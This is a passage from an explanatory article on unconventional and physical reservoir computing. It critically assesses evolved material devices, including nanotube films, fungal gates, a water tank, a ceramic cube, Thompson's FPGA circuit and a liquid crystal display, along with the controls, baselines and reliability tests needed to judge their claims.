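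If one of the 155 settings gives the right answer every time someone tests all 16 inputs, the device computes parity at that setting, even though the search found it by luck. Repeating the test also helps to rule out noise. If the readings came in a new random order on every test, a given hit would have at most a 1 in 12,870 chance of recurring, because the owner has now fixed the polarity. In that case, all 155 settings would probably fail a single retest.

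A repeatable hit doesn't show that the material is particularly suited to parity. Under the same assumptions, the search would find just as many settings for any other function with eight 1s in its table. A hit also doesn't suggest that the search would work for larger problems. For five-input parity the probability is about one in 300 million, so a million random settings would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of producing at least one hit. If a search of that size succeeded repeatedly, that would be good evidence that the material's responses have some helpful structure.

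### Training the readout

Reservoir computing relies less on searching for settings and more on training the readout. Dale, Miller and colleagues (2018) say in *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* that this training is typically a single step of linear regression, which finds the weighted sum with the smallest squared error.

According to *OpenPRC* (2026), a framework for evaluating physical reservoirs, a reservoir's computational power depends on its fading memory of recent inputs and its nonlinearity. The nonlinearity lets the material combine inputs in ways that a weighted sum can't.

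XOR shows how a linear readout helps separate the material's work from the readout's. Suppose the readout adds w₁ times the first bit to w₂ times the second and answers 1 if the total exceeds θ. The answers for 00 and 11 must be 0, so 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, which together give w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2θ. The answers for 01 and 10 must be 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ, which gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. No weights can satisfy both conditions. Now suppose the material has a third electrode that reads 1 only when both inputs are 1. With weights 1, 1 and −2, the totals for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. The readout still only adds, so the material has done the step that the readout couldn't.

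This reasoning works only if the readout is small. With three electrodes and a constant offset, a linear readout can usually produce all 16 two-input functions, because a flat surface can split four points scattered in three dimensions in any way. More generally, a linear readout with as many independent readings as training examples can fit any training labels perfectly, even meaningless ones. Dehghani also notes that a reservoir can respond richly while depending on an external readout to extract anything useful.

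### A tank of water

In 2003, Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka of the University of Sussex used water as a reservoir. The *List of Physical Visualizations* describes a transparent tank hung over an overhead projector, with four LEGO motors to vibrate the water. A camera recorded the ripples. A perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, then classified the images.

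The first task was XOR. In the photographs reproduced in *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves* (2023), the left motor alone represents 10, the right motor alone 01, both motors 11, and still water 00. The perceptron learned to separate the patterns. It couldn't have done so from the two bits alone, so something between the motors and the perceptron combined them nonlinearly.

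The nonlinearity could have come from the water, from light passing through the ripples, or from the software that filtered each image before the perceptron received it. One way to find out would be to simulate a surface on which waves simply add and use the same optics, filter and perceptron.

The second task was to tell the spoken word "zero" from "one". According to Heil (2021), the experimenters converted 20 recordings of each word, all from one person, into motor frequencies. The perceptron reached about 99 per cent accuracy on its training data with the water and 75 per cent when it received the speech data directly. *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution* also reports that the perceptron learned the task better with the water.

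The 75 per cent baseline is a valuable control because it shows that the perceptron couldn't do as well alone. But it doesn't show how well the system would recognise a new recording. According to the 2023 review, the software reduced each frame to 50 values, while Heil quotes the experimenters as saying that the water added 700 dimensions. If the perceptron received one set of values per recording, it would have had more inputs than the 40 recordings on either figure, and its weights could probably have fitted any labels. Retraining it with the labels "zero" and "one" assigned to the recordings at random would have tested this.

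### Gates mined from a fungus

Some researchers look for logic gates in a material without training anything. Roberts and Adamatzky (2021), in *Mining logical circuits in fungi*, put platinum electrodes into hemp shavings colonised by oyster mushroom mycelium, the network of threads from which the mushrooms grow. Four electrodes carried the input bits, with −5 volts for a 0 and 5 volts for a 1. They applied the 16 possible inputs in order, from 0000 to 1111, and held each for an hour.

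Seven output channels recorded the fungus's voltage once a second. A channel's output was 1 if its voltage had a positive or negative peak beyond a chosen threshold during the hour, and 0 otherwise. Roberts and Adamatzky applied 32 thresholds, from 20 to 175 millivolts, and ran the whole sequence 14 times on the same block.

The paper on fungi reports 3,136 four-input functions, of which 470 were different. The larger number is the number of combinations of run, channel and threshold (14 × 7 × 32), each of which gives some truth table whatever is between the electrodes. Of these tables, 475 were all 0s or all 1s. The 470 is also less impressive than it sounds, because raising the threshold can only turn 1s into 0s, and a single recording can therefore yield up to 17 different tables without any change in the fungus. Across the 98 recordings, 470 is an average of fewer than five different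 functions per recording.

The fixed order of the inputs is a bigger problem. The experimenters found only three single gates, NAND (145 times), OR (46 times) and AND (eight times). NAND gives 0 only for 1111, which was always the last input, so a channel with peaks in every hour except the last would also produce NAND. OR could mean peaks in every hour except the first, and AND could mean a peak only in the last. Presenting the inputs in random order would separate the effect of the input from the effect of time.

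Roberts and Adamatzky acknowledge that the circuits varied greatly, and attribute this to the living mycelium's growth. Anyone who wants to use a gate needs to know how many functions recurred on the same channel at the same threshold. Roberts and Adamatzky describe no run on damp hemp without the fungus, so it is hard to know how many of the 470 functions depended on the fungus.

In *Logics in fungal mycelium networks*, Adamatzky, Ayres and colleagues (2021) also derived logic gates from spikes, using a simulation of electrical waves crossing a microscope image of a fungal colony. They treated an impulse at an input electrode as a 1 and no impulse as a 0. They read a spike at an output electrode as a 1, and counted spikes less than 200 time steps apart as simultaneous. An output electrode that spiked at about the same moment after inputs 01 and 10, but not after 11, therefore gave an XOR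 at that moment.

For one pair of input electrodes, the 16 output electrodes gave 79 gates in total. Of these, 54 just copied one of the inputs, and only one was XOR. The simulation could give seven kinds of gate, so if all seven had been equally likely, about 11 of the 79 would have been XOR. This shows why one can't assume that every order of readings is equally likely.

### Controls

Adamatzky and colleagues also modelled the colony as a network of resistors and capacitors, and tested 1,000 networks with random component values. The networks produced AND, OR, AND-NOT and gates that pass on one input, but never XOR. They were meant to model the fungus, but they also serve as a control. Because random passive components can produce AND, finding AND in a fungus is little evidence that the fungus contributes anything special; finding XOR would be stronger evidence.

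Replacing the material with wires or resistors is useful for evolved films too. The output of a network of ordinary resistors is a weighted sum of the input voltages, so applying a single threshold to it can't produce XOR. If the apparatus still produces XOR with resistors in place of the film, the nonlinear step must be in the electronics or the software.

An even simpler control is to remove the material. Signals may leak between the electrodes or through the circuit board, and an evolutionary search will use any leak that raises the score. The experimenter should run a new search on the empty slide, with as many trials as before, rather than reuse the old configuration voltages. The first search tuned those voltages with the film in place, and the empty slide might work at different ones.

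Training the same readout on the raw inputs shows what it can do without the material. For the flower sorter, this means giving the four measurements to a classifier no more powerful than the software that reads the film. If this classifier sorts the flowers as well as the system with the film does, the task doesn't require the film, although the film may still be responding to the flowers in an interesting way.

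Randomly reassigning the species labels among the 75 training flowers and repeating the whole search shows how much the search and readout can fit by chance. If searches with shuffled labels reached 45 per cent, for example, that would be the baseline for the 69 per cent that Clegg and colleagues' films averaged in training, rather than the one-third expected from guessing. Researchers use a similar control for classifiers trained on the internal states of neural networks.

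Shuffling is less useful for a gate with two inputs, because there are only six ways to assign two 1s and two 0s to the four input combinations. Two of these are XOR and XNOR, and the other four copy or invert one input. Comparing how long the search takes to find each of several different functions is more informative.

### A baseline for a ceramic cube

In *Lead Zirconate Titanate Reservoir Computing for Classification of Written and Spoken Digits*, Buckley, Schumm and colleagues (2026) apply the raw-input control to a 1.5-centimetre cube of piezoelectric ceramic, which deforms when a voltage is applied. They convert each digit to 1,024 black or white pixels, feed these as a rapid sequence of voltages to eight pads on the cube, and record up to 8,192 readings from a ninth. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, then classifies the digit.

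They train the same classifier without the cube in three ways: on the raw pixels, on sums of eight neighbouring pixels in the sequence, and on pixels with random noise added. The third way tests whether the cube helps only by adding noise. For comparison, they also train a convolutional neural network, a standard image classifier, on the black and white images.

| Method | Written digits | Spoken digits |
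|---|---|---|
| Best regression without the cube | 86.6% | 88.1% |
| Regression on the cube's readings | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 97.4% | 90.1% |

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the written digits right, the regression alone gets 86.6 per cent, and the whole system gets 89.0 per cent. The regression alone therefore achieves 76.6 of the 79 percentage points by which the whole system beats guessing. The cube adds 2.4 points, which reduces the errors from 134 to 110 per thousand digits. On the spoken digits, the whole system gets 88.2 per cent right, but the cube adds almost nothing. Without the baselines, the cube would have seemed equally useful on both tasks.

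Buckley and colleagues conclude that reservoirs help most with problems of intermediate difficulty, which are too hard for a linear classifier but not for the reservoir. This is plausible, but two data sets are weak evidence for a general rule. It is also unclear how much of the 2.4 points is due to the ceramic in particular. The cube turns 1,024 pixels into 8,192 readings for the regression, more than any of the three baselines provides. A random nonlinear formula that also produced 8,192 numbers from the pixels would be a fairer comparison, as would a tangle of diodes and capacitors in place of the cube.

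### What a material could contribute to other tasks

A good score on one task doesn't guarantee that a reservoir will be useful for others, as *A perspective on physical reservoir computing with nanomagnetic devices* (2022) points out. CHARC, the method that Stepney and co-workers used to compare the nanotube film with simulated networks, addresses this by measuring the material's general properties. Dale and colleagues use three measures:

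- Kernel rank measures how well the reservoir separates different inputs. Roughly, one feeds in many different input streams and counts how many independent patterns of readings they produce.
- Generalisation rank is a similar count for input streams that are nearly alike. It should usually be low, because a reservoir that responds very differently to similar inputs will fit noise.
- Linear memory capacity measures how much of its recent input the reservoir retains. One trains a readout to reproduce the input from one step ago, another for two steps ago, and so on, then adds up the squared correlations between the true and reproduced inputs.

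For example, if the squared correlations were 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first four steps and zero after that, the memory capacity would be 1.9.

CHARC explores the range of behaviours a material can produce by using novelty search, an evolutionary method that favours configurations that behave differently from those already found and does not reward success at any task. Dale and colleagues divide the space of possible values into cubes ten units wide and count how many the material occupies after 2,000 generations.

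The nanotube film occupied fewer cubes than a simulated network of only 25 nodes. The search found few, if any, configurations with a memory capacity above 5, and the highest ranks were about half the maximum set by the number of output electrodes. By contrast, a simulated reservoir built from one nonlinear node and a delay line came close to a network of 200 nodes.

These figures help show which part of an apparatus does the work. The NARMA-30 benchmark depends on inputs up to 30 steps back and, according to Dale and colleagues, needs a memory capacity above 30. If an apparatus containing this film did well at NARMA-30, most of the memory would have to be outside the film, perhaps in a PC that stored earlier inputs. *OpenPRC* notes that a reservoir's memory capacity can't exceed its number of effective states, so the number of electrodes also sets a limit.

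Dale and colleagues tested whether the three measures mean the same thing in different materials. They trained small neural networks to predict a simulated reservoir's error on four benchmarks from the measures, then used these networks to predict the film's errors. The predictions were good for most tasks, but not for nonlinear channel equalisation. This supports using CHARC to compare materials, but the film was a fairly easy case. Performance is easier to predict when nearly every configuration does poorly, as Dale and colleagues observe of small simulated networks.

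A low count may also mean that the search got stuck before it found everything the film could do. The count depends on the size of the cubes and the length of the search. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) asks researchers to document all such arbitrary choices, including the length of the input stream and the threshold used in calculating rank, so that their results can be compared.

### Counting the cost of each run

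Even when the material does something the readout can't, operating it may take more computing than it saves. Stepney separates the work of setting up a device from the work of running it. Computer scientists usually leave out compiling and testing when they measure how much work an algorithm takes to run. Similarly, one can spread the work of searching for configuration voltages over all the later runs, but the readout's arithmetic counts in full on every run. Stepney warns that computation in the search and the readout can hide how much work unconventional computing really takes.

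Mohid's search took about 15,000 presentations of a flower. That would add 0.015 presentations per flower if the resulting device went on to sort a million flowers, but 100 per flower if it sorted only 150 before the film drifted and needed a new search. The per-flower figure is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of how long the configuration will last.

The PC has to repeat the readout for every flower. Each time, it averages up to 800 readings from each of three electrodes, which takes about 2,400 additions. A linear classifier that worked directly from the four measurements would need 12 multiplications and 12 additions. An analogue circuit could do the averaging, but in the system as built, the PC does far more arithmetic to read the film than it would to classify the flower with a simple program.

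The ceramic cube has the same difficulty. With 8,192 readings and ten possible digits, the regression needs 81,920 multiplications per image, compared with 10,240 for the raw pixels. A fairer comparison than regression on the pixels would be a neural network with a single hidden layer of 79 nodes, working directly from the pixels, because it would need about as many multiplications as the regression on the cube's readings. Recording the cube's response takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but the experimenters then wait two seconds for the cube to settle before presenting the next digit.

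## Testing the device outside the conditions it was trained in

An evolutionary search scores a material in one laboratory, usually on one sample with one set of electronics. Anyone who uses the result later will change some of those conditions. If the claim was that a film computes a certain function at certain configuration voltages, some failures under the new conditions count against that claim much more than others.

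| What changes | What a failure would show |
|---|---|
| Inputs the search never used | The claim is false if its domain includes them. The search may have fitted only its examples. |
| Time | The claim no longer holds, though it may have been true on the day of the first test. |
| Temperature | The claim is false at that temperature and may still hold over a narrower range. |
| Position on the same chip or film | The configuration relies on local details. The claim about the first position stands. |
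| A second copy | The recipe and the voltages don't fully specify a working device. The first copy may be fine. |
| Size | The method may not extend to larger problems. This is no evidence against the small device. |
| Connection to other devices | The device may work alone, but it can't yet serve as a part. |

All of this depends on someone having stated the domain before the test.

### New inputs, and a gate that has none

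Mohid also used nanotube films to steer a simulated robot. The robot's distance sensors set the signals going into the film, and the film's outputs set the speeds of two motors. Mohid took 11 controllers that had each explored a whole map without a collision and ran them on two maps not used during the search. Only one of the 11 fully explored a new map, and it did not fully explore the other.

In a separate experiment, Mohid evolved controllers on three mazes in turn and tested them on three others. Controllers solved the first new maze in four of the five runs, the second in two and the third in three. Training on several mazes may have helped, but the task was also different, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

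This kind of test doesn't work for a logic gate. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the search uses all of them. Holding one back doesn't help. Without 11, for example, the search couldn't distinguish XOR from OR, because both give the same outputs for 00, 01 and 10. The owner can try slightly different voltages for the same bits, but any other test has to change something besides the input.

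A change in temperature alone can expose a fault. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate that researchers evolved for 27 °C. It gave a spurious response that grew as they raised the temperature to 180 °C, so they evolved another AND gate for 180 °C. They also proposed evolving several circuits, each for part of the temperature range. This would widen the range over which the device works, but something would have to measure the temperature and choose the circuit, and that mechanism would also be part of the device.

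### Thompson's tone discriminator

The best-studied example is the circuit that inspired evolution in materio. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by writing to a memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from.

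The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. The output had to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, and the waves' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

The search kept a population of 50 circuits. It tested each one on the real chip with ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier attempts had failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, so small improvements did not raise a circuit's score. The new search ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. The last visible faults, occasional spikes in the output, disappeared at around generation 4,100.

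Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. A program fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and kept each change if the score didn't fall. This left a working core of 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing one such cell, whose output wasn't connected to anything, made it much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

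This search for idle cells also showed how a short test can miss a fault. Fixing certain cells in one corner individually lowered the score too little for the program to detect, but the loss was obvious once the program had fixed all of them. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the rare spikes that fixing each cell caused.

### Other tones, temperatures and chips

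The circuit did well on inputs it had not been trained on. At the temperature of the original experiment, its output was a steady 5 volts for every tested frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, it switched rapidly from one voltage to the other, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. So the claim about two tones extends to these two wide bands, but not to the gap between them.

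Changing the temperature moved the bands. During the search, the chip's case had been at about 31 °C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the higher tone began dropping briefly to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows and cooled it to 23.5 °C, less than three degrees below that range, the output for the lower tone began jumping briefly to 5 volts.

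Thompson considered this failure unsurprising, since the circuit could measure time only through properties such as resistance and capacitance, which vary with temperature. His explanation seems right, and it makes the failure fairly harmless to a claim that specifies a temperature, though the failure would seriously limit the chip's use in a telephone.

He next loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7 per cent, but another circuit in the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new region. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of tests, the search had recovered perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit lost some of its score, but another worked perfectly.

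A loss of 7 per cent could mean that the output was at the wrong level for about 7 per cent of one tone. It could also mean that the output was always on the correct side of the logic threshold but slightly short of its full voltage. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the difference would matter a great deal to a user.

The circuit's performance also got worse on a second chip of the same type. People sometimes overstate this as a complete failure. Harding, Miller and Rietman describe a similar result from Huelsbergen and colleagues, whose evolved oscillator still oscillated on another chip, but at a slightly different frequency.

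The 1,800 bits therefore don't specify a tone discriminator by themselves. A full specification also has to include the chip, the region and the temperature. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from separate batches and held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring each circuit on its performance across all of them. He warned that success wasn't certain, because no search could cover every combination of conditions. If it worked, a buyer could load the bits into a new chip with some confidence, though that chip would still need testing.

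### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and Paul Layzell later studied at length how the circuit works. They began by drawing it as if its cells were ordinary logic gates, although it breaks the usual design rules by feeding signals back without a clock. The drawing has three parts. When the input voltage goes high, the feedback loops in the first two settle to fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds. The third holds the output steady.

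The circuit measures the length of each high pulse, which is 0.5 milliseconds in a 1 kHz wave and 0.05 milliseconds in a 10 kHz wave. The output takes the correct value for a pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. This also happens with a single pulse, which the search never tested.

Nothing seems to happen on the chip during the pulse. Power consumption falls to its resting level, and neither probes nor a special circuit for catching very brief signals found activity in any of the feedback loops. Yet the chip's state after a long pulse must differ from its state after a short one. A computer simulation didn't reproduce the behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

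Thompson and Layzell ruled out several explanations, including heat from the circuit itself. They guessed that a small unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip was slowly charging or discharging during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it. They did understand the later steps. Whatever changes during the pulse affects how the first part of the circuit oscillates when the pulse ends, and the other two parts convert that difference into a steady output. The circuit depends on small delays in the signals between its parts. The unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of those signals, and varying the delays in a simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells.

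Some simple electronic systems run normally for a long while and then abruptly change their behaviour, which the original five-second tests would almost never catch. Even this incomplete account gives reason to think that a slow build-up towards such a change is very unlikely in Thompson's circuit, because the circuit returns to the same stable logic state during every high pulse. The account is less useful for predicting how the circuit will do on a new chip, since that depends on the timing mechanism, which the researchers couldn't identify.

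### The liquid crystal display

Harding and Miller wanted to know whether a search could use a material not made for computing. They took an ordinary liquid crystal display off its controller and laid it on a circuit board with 64 contacts. Switches could connect each contact to an input signal, an output recorder, ground or one of five constant voltages between −10 and 10 volts, or leave it unconnected. The search set the connections and the voltages.

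The board's contacts were positioned roughly on the display. Because the display had over 200 connections, many of the contacts touched more than one. Nobody knew the display's internal structure or electrical characteristics.

Their first computing task was a version of Thompson's, with quarter-second bursts of 100 Hz and 5 kHz tones. The output was supposed to stay below 0.1 volts for the low tone and above it for the high one. Mohid reports that 10 per cent of the runs succeeded. Even the example that Harding, Miller and Rietman present as a success had an unstable output, which was on the correct side of 0.1 volts only most of the time.

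The second task was to steer a simulated robot with two distance sensors and two motors around a walled space. Mohid reports a success rate of 36 per cent on the first map, and adds that 35 per cent of the evolved solutions could explore a second map. The 10 and 36 per cent success rates measure how often the search found a configuration that passed, not how often such a configuration would pass again.

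For logic gates, Harding and Miller used 0 and 1 volts as inputs and counted an output above 0.1 volts as a 1. They presented each of the four inputs three times, so a perfect gate scored 12, and they counted 10 or more as a good result. This standard is low, because a gate could score 10 while giving the wrong answer to the input 11 in two of its three trials.

Luck could also produce a good score. If the output were random on every trial, like a coin toss, it would be right at least 10 times out of 12 with probability 79/4,096, or about one in 52. A search through a few hundred configurations would therefore produce several such scores by chance, on average. Real liquid crystal is presumably less erratic than a coin, and Harding, Miller and Rietman report gates with digital behaviour. But they add that the behaviour "can be intermittent", so one would want to see each gate pass a second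 test.

In stability tests, a working tone discriminator failed when the experimenters reloaded it. When they continued the search from the population that contained it, the behaviour came back within two or three generations, which would have taken two or three minutes. Harding also re-tested a robot controller, first running the same configuration ten times and then loading other configurations between runs. Mohid reports that its scores got worse in both cases.

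One possible explanation is that the liquid crystal retains some effect of earlier voltages. *Evolutionary computation based on nanocomposite training* (2020), a thesis on mixtures of nanotubes and liquid crystal, treats the search as covering both the configuration voltages and the states the material can reach in response to them. If the display is similar, the saved voltages are only part of the solution. Harding, Miller and Rietman leave open whether the instability came from the liquid crystal or another component. They also say that more work is needed to prove that the liquid crystal was responsible for the results at all. Running the same search without the liquid crystal could help to settle this.

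The lower scores could also be due to luck in the search, which picks the configuration with the highest of many noisy scores. Chance usually raises that score, so the configuration's average on later tests will be lower even if the material hasn't changed. Repeating the test many times would help to separate these explanations. Scores that scatter around a steady average would suggest luck, a continuing decline would suggest drift, and scores that depend on what the experimenter loaded beforehand would suggest memory.

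A failure after reloading the same settings matters more to the original claim than a failure on a second chip. The claim was that the display discriminates tones at certain settings, and it didn't do so when the experimenters restored those settings. One could keep the claim by redefining the device to include the search, which retunes the display whenever it stops working. But each search needs examples with known answers, which are easy to get for two tones and could be hard to get for a medical diagnosis.

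### What a clean test record shows

If a device fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. A device with a failure rate above 0.3 per cent would therefore pass all 1,000 trials less than 5 per cent of the time, so passing them all shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For other numbers of trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

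The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. At 32 milliseconds each, as in Mohid's flower experiment, 1,000 trials take 32 seconds. They may show that the film was reliable for that half-minute, but not that it will be reliable the next day. Repeating the whole test on several days would provide better evidence of that than making the first test longer.

How the trials are divided among the inputs also matters. If a gate receives each of its four inputs 250 times and never fails, the bound on the failure rate for any one input is about 1.2 per cent. Anyone who plans to use the gate mostly with input 11 should rely on that weaker bound.

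Mohid's re-tests of nanotube films cover long periods but involve few trials. Nine months after evolving a tone discriminator, Mohid reapplied the final settings to the same film and measured the average gap between successive switches of the output from 0 to 1. There were five trials in each of four circumstances: after restarting the Mecobo board, after leaving it idle for a day, after applying other signals, and immediately after a previous trial. The gap had originally been 14 samples, and it was 14 again in 18 of the 20 trials and 13 in the other two.

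The device never failed in 20 trials if the gap is allowed to be off by one sample, which puts the failure rate below about 14 per cent. If the gap has to be exactly 14, it failed twice, and the rate could be as high as 28 per cent. The evidence for any one circumstance is weaker, since five trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 45 per cent.

A second film did equally well after three months. An output that had been at 1 for 40 per cent of the time was at 1 for 40 per cent again in 19 of 20 trials, and for 39 per cent in the other. These results are much better than Harding's and suggest that a dry film of nanotubes and polymer holds its configuration better than a liquid crystal display does.

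However, neither test repeated a whole computation. The settings Mohid lists for the first test include a 900 Hz input but not the 500 Hz tone that the film was supposed to distinguish from it. The second test used only configuration signals and gave the film no problem to solve. So the tests support the claim that the films respond consistently, which any later computation would need, but a film could pass both and still confuse the two tones.

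### From one gate to a hundred

A failure rate that is tolerable for a single gate can be too high when many gates are linked. Suppose 100 gates each fail independently 0.3 per cent of the time, and any failure spoils the result. The probability that all 100 work is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent, so about 26 per cent of runs fail.

The 0.3 per cent was the highest failure rate compatible with each gate passing 1,000 trials without a failure. The true rate could be much lower, but an owner with no other evidence can't promise that. To be confident that fewer than 1 per cent of runs fail, the owner would have to show that each gate fails in no more than about 0.01 per cent of trials, which takes roughly 30,000 trials of each gate without a failure. At 32 milliseconds a trial, that is only 16 minutes of testing per gate, so the number of trials is a smaller obstacle than the variety of conditions.

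Independence is a strong assumption too. If all 100 gates fail together whenever the room gets too warm, and at no other time, only 0.3 per cent of runs go wrong, compared with 30 per cent if no two gates ever fail in the same run. The arithmetic also doesn't account for the fact that some failures do no harm. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is, so it can block an error from an earlier gate.

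Linking gates can cause failures that testing a single gate would not reveal. The invented XOR film takes inputs of 0 or 1 volt, but its outputs range from 0.21 to 0.74 volts. Feeding one film's output directly into another would therefore give the second film voltages it hasn't been tested at. A switch that restores each signal to 0 or 1 volt would fix this. The second film would also draw some current from the first, which might change the first film's output. Thompson and Layzell had a similar problem. Routing internal signals off the chip to measure them sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour.

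Mohid's robot controllers did much worse when the film stayed the same but the rest of the system changed. Mohid took 13 configurations that had worked with a simulated robot and connected them to a real one. None explored the full map in 5,000 moves, and the best four covered half of it after several collisions. Mohid attributes this to differences between the simulated and real robots, noise, and the cable that tied the robot to the computer. If that is right, the film may still have been turning sensor signals into motor speeds as it did before. It would then still be correct to say that the film computes that function, but not that it can steer a robot outside the simulator.

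## Deciding whether tests can replace a theory of the device

A thousand trials without a failure put an upper bound on a film's failure rate under the test conditions. An owner who wants to rely on the film next month, or for untested inputs, needs a reason to expect it to behave the same way. A physical theory of the device would provide one. The owner of an evolved film has only a phenomenological theory, a tested summary of inputs and outputs, and has to decide how far it justifies that expectation.

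### The requirement and its exception

In 2014, Horsman and colleagues wrote that encoding data in a device relies on "knowing exactly how the physical system works". They added that without confidence in the square there is no computing, only experiment or engineering. Nobody knows how Harding and Miller's evolved liquid crystal display works, so it does not seem to count as computing by this standard.

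Yet when they discuss the display, they allow people to build a descriptive model of it from experiments and to compute with it within the range of those experiments. They object only to using it beyond that range, because the model gives no way to extrapolate. These statements are consistent if "knowing how it works" means being able to predict what each encoded input will do. A table of results can be enough to predict that, at least for the inputs in the table. A physical theory would then extend the range over which someone can compute, but computing wouldn't require one.

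It is less clear what counts as within the range. No new flower will match a test flower exactly, so the owner of the flower sorter has to fill the gaps between tests. Horsman and colleagues mention continuity arguments, which assume that similar inputs give similar outputs. Suppose a film gives 0.72 volts for an input of 0.9 volts and 0.76 volts for an input of 1.1 volts, and its decoding threshold is 0.5 volts. If the output never changes by more than 2 volts per volt of input, an input of 1 volt must give at least 0.56 volts, which is above the threshold. If it can change by 5 volts per volt, the output could be as low as 0.26 volts, which is below the threshold.

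The two readings can't establish which limit applies, because a narrow dip between them would leave both unchanged. The limit has to come from knowledge of the material, such as a reason why this kind of film can't respond so sharply. Filling the gaps between readings therefore takes a little physical theory, though much less than explaining how the film sorts flowers.

Testing input levels that are closer together makes the gaps smaller, but this is practical only when there are few inputs. At 32 milliseconds per test, trying every combination of ten levels per input takes less than six minutes for four inputs (10,000 combinations) and about ten years for ten inputs (ten billion combinations).

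### Slime moulds and soap films

A slime mould can find a short path through a maze. In their 2018 chapter, Horsman and colleagues describe experiments in which Nakagaki and colleagues let a mould fill a maze about 4 centimetres across, then put food at the entrance and exit. Over eight hours the mould withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes.

The mould did this in most of the 19 experiments, but in two no path formed, and in three it stayed in every branch. When two routes differed in length by 20 per cent, a mould that settled on one always took the shorter. When they differed by 2 per cent, it took the shorter route five times and the longer one six times, which is no better than chance.

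Horsman and colleagues conclude that anyone computing with the mould must accept quite a large ε and run it several times. If each run has a 6 in 11 chance of giving the longer of the two similar routes, five independent runs would all give that route about 5 per cent of the time. The user could therefore run five moulds, measure the routes and keep the shortest, but measuring and comparing them would then be part of the computation.

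The record supports this modest claim for mazes of this size. Researchers have a partial explanation, that food changes how often parts of the mould contract, but the user doesn't need it to know that the mould can't resolve a 2 per cent difference. Each run changes the organism, so the user does have to assume that the next mould will behave like the earlier ones, whereas the owner of a nanotube film can test the same film they will later use.

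We have a better physical theory of soap films than of slime moulds. A film between pegs only has to reach a shape that no small change can shorten, so it does not always form the shortest network, although popular accounts say it does. For four pegs at the corners of a 10 by 12 centimetre rectangle, there are two such shapes. Each has two junctions joined by a central strip, and two more strips run from each junction to the nearest pegs. If the central strip is parallel to the longer sides, the total length is 12 + 10√3, or about 29.3 centimetres. If it is parallel to the shorter sides, the total is 10 + 12√3, or about 30.8 centimetres.

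Someone who believed the popular theory would accept the second network as the shortest, although it is 5 per cent too long. For ten pegs there are over two million patterns in which eight junctions could connect them, though most won't fit a given arrangement of pegs. The corrected theory is more useful because it implies that the user should form the film several times and compare the results. But people had to test films, or at least look at them closely, to learn which theory to believe.

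### D-Wave's machines since 2014

D-Wave makes quantum annealers, whose chips contain superconducting circuits that act like tiny magnets, called spins. The user encodes a problem by setting how strongly pairs of spins influence each other. The machine starts with a strong field that keeps the spins in a simple quantum state, then weakens the field and strengthens the pairwise influences. If it does this slowly enough, the spins should end up near a lowest-energy arrangement, which represents the best solution.

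In 2014 Horsman and colleagues reported that even D-Wave had come to doubt that this simple theory could predict what its machines could compute. Researchers had begun to treat the machines as black boxes, matching outputs to inputs. Nobody doubted quantum mechanics, but a sound general theory of physics doesn't by itself provide a theory of a particular device.

King, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, tested a physical theory of the machine directly. They ran it for only nanoseconds at a time on spin glasses, which are sets of spins with randomly chosen influences. They then compared the results with the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Their main measure was the correlation between two spins. To find it, one counts up as 1 and down as −1, multiplies the two values in each run and averages the products. The error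 is

ε_c = √( Σ(c − c̃)² / Σc̃² )

where c is the machine's correlation for a pair of spins, c̃ is the correct one, and the sums cover all pairs. In an invented case with three pairs, if the correct correlations are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 and the machine gives 0.48, −0.52 and 0.51, the error is about 3.5 per cent.

King and colleagues used supercomputers to calculate correct answers for small problems. They could check square grids of up to 8 × 8 spins, and the machine's error stayed roughly constant as these grids grew. On highly connected layouts called bicliques, the error rose with size, and they attributed this increase to the small size of the systems.

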